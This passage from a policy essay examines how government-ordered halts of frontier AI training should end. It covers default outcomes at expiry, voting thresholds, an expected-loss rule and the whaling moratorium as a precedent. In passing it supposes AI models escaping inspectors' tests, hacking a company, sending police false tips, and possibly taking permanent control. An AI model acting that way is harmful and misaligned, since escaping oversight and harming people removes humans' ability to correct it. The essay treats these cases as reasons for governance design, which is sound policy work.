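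A vote to renew the halt can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. If a few governments trade their votes for aid or chips, the developer may resume training a model that inspectors have just found to be dangerous.

### The halt continues until the developer shows that its model is safe

The best-known proposal of this kind is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It would ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban would not cover every halted training run.

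The statement had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that, unlike the 2023 letter, it did not call for a temporary pause.

The case for making a developer show that training is safe before resuming it is strongest when the developer holds most of the evidence, because the developer then gains nothing by stalling the inspectors. Governments already require this of drug companies, which must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it.

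It is hard to tell when these conditions have been met. Scientists could dispute for years whether they had reached a broad consensus, and the statement gives no figure for public support. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban "misguided and potentially dangerous". A halt after a single incident could avoid much of this difficulty if it depended on a narrow test of the repair. For a longer halt, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have world leaders weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths.

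### Training resumes under limits

An intermediate default could take several forms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a compute ceiling, which forbids any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Under a monitoring rule, the developer could train at full size while inspectors in the data centre read the logs. Under case-by-case permission, the developer would need the agency's approval before each run.

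Under any of these limits, neither side loses everything if they fail to agree. The developer gets its computers back, and the inspectors can finish a late report while training goes on. The limits can also be as strict as the danger requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a range from a mild slowdown to a full stop, and adds that governments would need ways to verify each other's compliance.

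Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving even under a compute ceiling lower than the computation developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms get better. If software efficiency grows three- to fourfold a year, a developer restricted to half its former computation would make up the difference in six to eight months. The ceiling would therefore have to fall over time to keep capabilities from rising.

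Case-by-case permission needs its own default for applications the agency does not answer. If unanswered applications count as refused, the agency can recreate the halt by not answering them. Letting developers start after 30 days without an answer would prevent this, but it would also reward them for applying when the agency is busiest.

### How the default changes what voters will accept

The default affects votes held long before it would apply. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard account. In its model, the person or body that writes the proposal, called the agenda setter, makes voters a single offer, and the default applies if they reject it. The worse the default is for a voter, the worse the proposal that voter will accept.

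Suppose legislators place rules for AI training on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete halt). The member with the deciding vote prefers 40 and dislikes other rules in proportion to their distance from 40. She accepts any proposal at least as close to 40 as the default is. The table compares what happens when an agency head who wants 90 alone writes the proposal with what happens when an assembly speaker who wants 10 alone writes it.

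| Default at expiry | What the deciding member accepts | Result if the agency head proposes | Result if the speaker proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training resumes (0) | 0 to 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Training resumes under limits (30) | 30 to 50 | 50 | 30 |
| The halt continues (100) | 0 to 100 | 90 | 10 |

An agency head who wants strict rules does well when the default is no rules. The deciding member thinks 80 is far too strict, but it is no worse for her than having no rules (0), so she votes for it. Under the intermediate default, she can refuse anything above 50. A moderate default protects the members in the middle, because an extreme one in either direction gives power to whoever writes the proposal.

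A higher threshold changes which member decides. If a renewal needs 70 of 100 votes, the agency head has to satisfy the 70th-strictest member. If that member prefers a strictness of 20 and the default is 0, the agency head can get at most 40, which is as far from 20 as the default is.

School budgets in Oregon offer some evidence of how the default outcome affects a vote. Before 1987, if voters rejected a district's proposed operating levy, spending often fell to zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept it at or above the previous year's dollar amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited districts' ability to use the threat of what would follow a rejection to win approval for large budgets.

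Unlike Oregon's voters, members of an assembly can usually propose amendments, but an emergency vote may leave no time for them. A law on halts could therefore guarantee a vote on at least one rival proposal, chosen by the opposition, before the final vote on renewal.

### A rule for comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that resuming is dangerous, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of a further halt that turns out to be needless. If training resumes, the expected loss is pL. If the halt continues, it is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Resuming is better only if

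pL < (1 − p)C.

Put another way, p has to be smaller than C / (C + L).

In an invented example, extending the halt of one developer's training run by 60 days would cost $300 million in idle chips, and a second escape would cost $3 billion to clean up. Extending the halt is worthwhile only if the chance of an escape after resuming is above about 9%. If inspectors put that chance at 5%, resuming has an expected loss of $150 million and extending the halt has an expected loss of $285 million (a 95% chance of wasting $300 million), so training should resume.

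If another 60 days of a halt on all frontier training would cost $100 billion and the feared disaster would cost $10 trillion, the break-even probability falls to just under 1%. At a probability of 0.5%, the expected loss from resuming training is $50 billion and the expected cost of continuing the halt is $99.5 billion, so the rule favors resuming. At 2%, the figures are $200 billion and $98 billion, so the rule favors continuing the halt.

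An expert who trusts the repair might put p at 0.5%, and one who suspects that the tests missed something might put it at 2%. A three-month investigation is unlikely to settle a difference that small. The rule is still useful because it shows what the experts disagree about. Inspectors could publish an estimate of p, with reasons, before each vote, so that members who reject it have to explain why.

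The loss may also be irreversible. If L includes human extinction, any finite value for it is largely guesswork. Treating L as infinite would rule out training forever whenever p is above zero, and would also have ruled out the training before the incident. C can be irreversible too, if a hostile government uses the halt to gain a lead that it never loses.

The calculation also assumes that continuing the halt prevents the loss, which is true only if someone uses the time to make the model safer. If p will be the same in 60 days, society bears the losses from the delay and then faces the same danger. An agency that wants more time should have to say what it expects to be different at the end.

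A failed renewal vote is also weak evidence about p. In September 2026, after several American AI executives called for a slowdown, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Because of that suspicion, China might vote against renewing a halt whatever the inspectors had found. A frightened assembly might also renew a halt despite a reassuring report. Legislators should therefore choose the default according to the kind of danger the halt addresses, and should not assume that a failed renewal vote means training is safe.

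### Whether Ackerman's premise applies to AI

Ackerman designed his rising majorities for a threat he thought the state would survive, so a government that ended an emergency too soon could still correct its mistake. This reasoning fails if an AI could kill everyone or take control permanently, because nobody could then correct the mistake. The Future of Life Institute lists human extinction among the possible results of building superintelligence. For such a danger, Ackerman's argument doesn't justify letting training resume merely because a renewal fell a few votes short.

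Most known incidents have been much smaller, though. When a model hacks a company or sends the police a false tip, governments and courts keep working as before, so Ackerman's premise holds well enough. It would be a mistake to give every halt the default that suits the worst imaginable incident.

An agency with the power to halt training could also abuse it. It might stop one company's training to help a better-connected rival, grant exemptions in return for political favors, or exempt the government's own models. A government that kept training while everyone else had to stop could gain far more power than Ackerman feared it would gain from preventive detention, so his worry about lasting emergency powers may apply even more strongly to AI.

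Enforcement is part of this problem, because a halt gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. At a public panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Hodak's objection is weak against a short halt, because frontier training currently needs huge numbers of chips and inspectors can concentrate on a few large data centres. It gets stronger as algorithms improve, because smaller collections of chips become dangerous and inspectors have to watch more and more people to enforce the same ban.

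With AI, both mistakes could be permanent. A reasonable response is to let some limits outlast the halt but take away the agency's discretion over them, including its power to choose who may train. After the expiry date, the same published limits would apply to every developer, including the government, and a court would enforce them.

### The whaling moratorium

One halt that continues by default has already lasted 40 years. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Under the clause, reproduced in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the Commission was to carry out a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest" and then consider other limits. The clause has no end date, and changing it takes three-quarters of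 the members voting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

Governments adopted the whaling moratorium partly because scientists did not know enough to set safe catch limits. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, the Commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years developing a method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But members had agreed that an inspection scheme must come first, and they argued for over a decade about observers on ships, DNA records of whale meat and who would pay.

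In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a package that would end the moratorium on a set date. For perhaps five years after that, countries would have been allowed to whale only in waters under national jurisdiction. This was close to an intermediate default, but some governments objected to any link between the inspection scheme and the end of the moratorium. By 2007 the talks had reached an impasse.

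The moratorium on commercial whaling was still in force after the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia, ended on 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Norway and Iceland still hunt whales commercially under formal objections to the moratorium, as does Japan, which left the Commission in 2019.

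| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Adopt the moratorium | 25 | 7 | 78% |
| 2005 | Japan's inspection scheme, which would have lifted the moratorium | 23 | 29 | 44% |
| 2018 | Declaration reaffirming the moratorium | 40 | 27 | 60% |
| 2018 | Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again | 27 | 41 | 40% |
| 2024 | Resolution supporting the moratorium | 37 | 12 | 76% |

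Japan's 2018 proposal would also have let a simple majority change the catch limits in future. Both it and the 2005 proposal fell well short of a simple majority, so the three-quarters rule did not decide either vote.

If the whaling moratorium had needed a three-quarters vote to continue, the 60% who reaffirmed it in 2018 would have been too few, and commercial whaling could have resumed. The 2024 resolution got just over 75%, and one more vote against it, such as Japan's, would have lowered that to 74%. Governments might have voted differently if the result had been binding, but on these figures, the default could have determined whether most members had 40 years without legal commercial whaling or an early return to it.

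Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) argues that some whale stocks are abundant and that the International Whaling Commission never properly considered changing the moratorium, as it was legally obliged to do by 1990. This criticism is partly fair. The scientific work was completed, though late, but the Commission never used the result to set commercial catch limits.

Conservationists think the moratorium succeeded. ORCA's *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026) credits it with halting the industrial slaughter of many populations and giving some a chance to recover. Many supporters no longer regard better science as a reason to end it. The 2018 declaration tasked the Commission with restoring whale populations to pre-industrial levels, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). The moratorium began as a response to scientific uncertainty, but the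 conditions for lifting it grew after scientists had reduced that uncertainty.

People who fear AI much more than delay may find this encouraging. But the promised review gave opponents very little, because there was no consequence if the Commission did not act on it. Japan, a major whaling country, also left the Commission. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left, and says it keeps to catch limits calculated by the Commission's method, so its exit did limited damage. A country with a leading AI developer could do much more harm by leaving a training halt.

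After a halt prompted by a single incident, training should probably resume by default, under monitoring that ends after perhaps 90 days. The case for continuing a halt by default is stronger when it covers all frontier training and responds to a danger that might be irreversible. In that case, the law should set the test for lifting the halt at the start, name the people who will apply it, and let an ordinary majority end the halt sooner. Without those terms, a minority could keep the halt in force long after the original reason for it had gone.

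### When the agency may order a second halt

Whichever default applies, the agency may later want to stop the same developer again. A waiting period alone would be too crude. The World Trade Organization makes governments wait at least as long as their last safeguard ran, but a developer could finish and release a dangerous model in that time. Requiring new evidence and nothing else is too easy to get round, since officials can nearly always find a slightly different report. The rules work better together:

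| Reason for the second halt | Who can order it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The agency head, at once | A court decides within seven days whether the evidence is new, and the halt ends if it is not |
| The same facts, within 90 days | The assembly | At least 60 of 100 members vote for it in advance |
| The same facts, after 90 days | The agency head | The halt can use only the days left under the 150-day limit |

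New evidence should mean evidence about what the model did or can do that the agency did not have, and could not reasonably have obtained, when the first halt ended. Another escape or a failed test would count, but a new expert opinion on the old logs would not. If the developer hid a log, the agency should be able to use it whenever it finds it, and the time during which the log was hidden should not count toward the limit. Neither the developer nor the agency should gain anything from renaming the model.

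The court's review comes after the order, so it does not slow the response to a real escape. Legislators could also agree in advance that a halt returns automatically if inspectors report another escape, much as the UN sanctions on Iran were meant to return through the snapback. This would be easier under monitoring, because the inspectors would still be on site.

Suppose the first halt ends on day 74 because a renewal falls five votes short, and on day 80 the agency head wants to reimpose it based on the same logs. The head would need 60 votes in the assembly. Without them, the head would have to wait until day 164 and could then stop training for at most 76 more days. If the inspectors report on day 90 that the model has escaped again during their tests, the head can order a new halt the same day.
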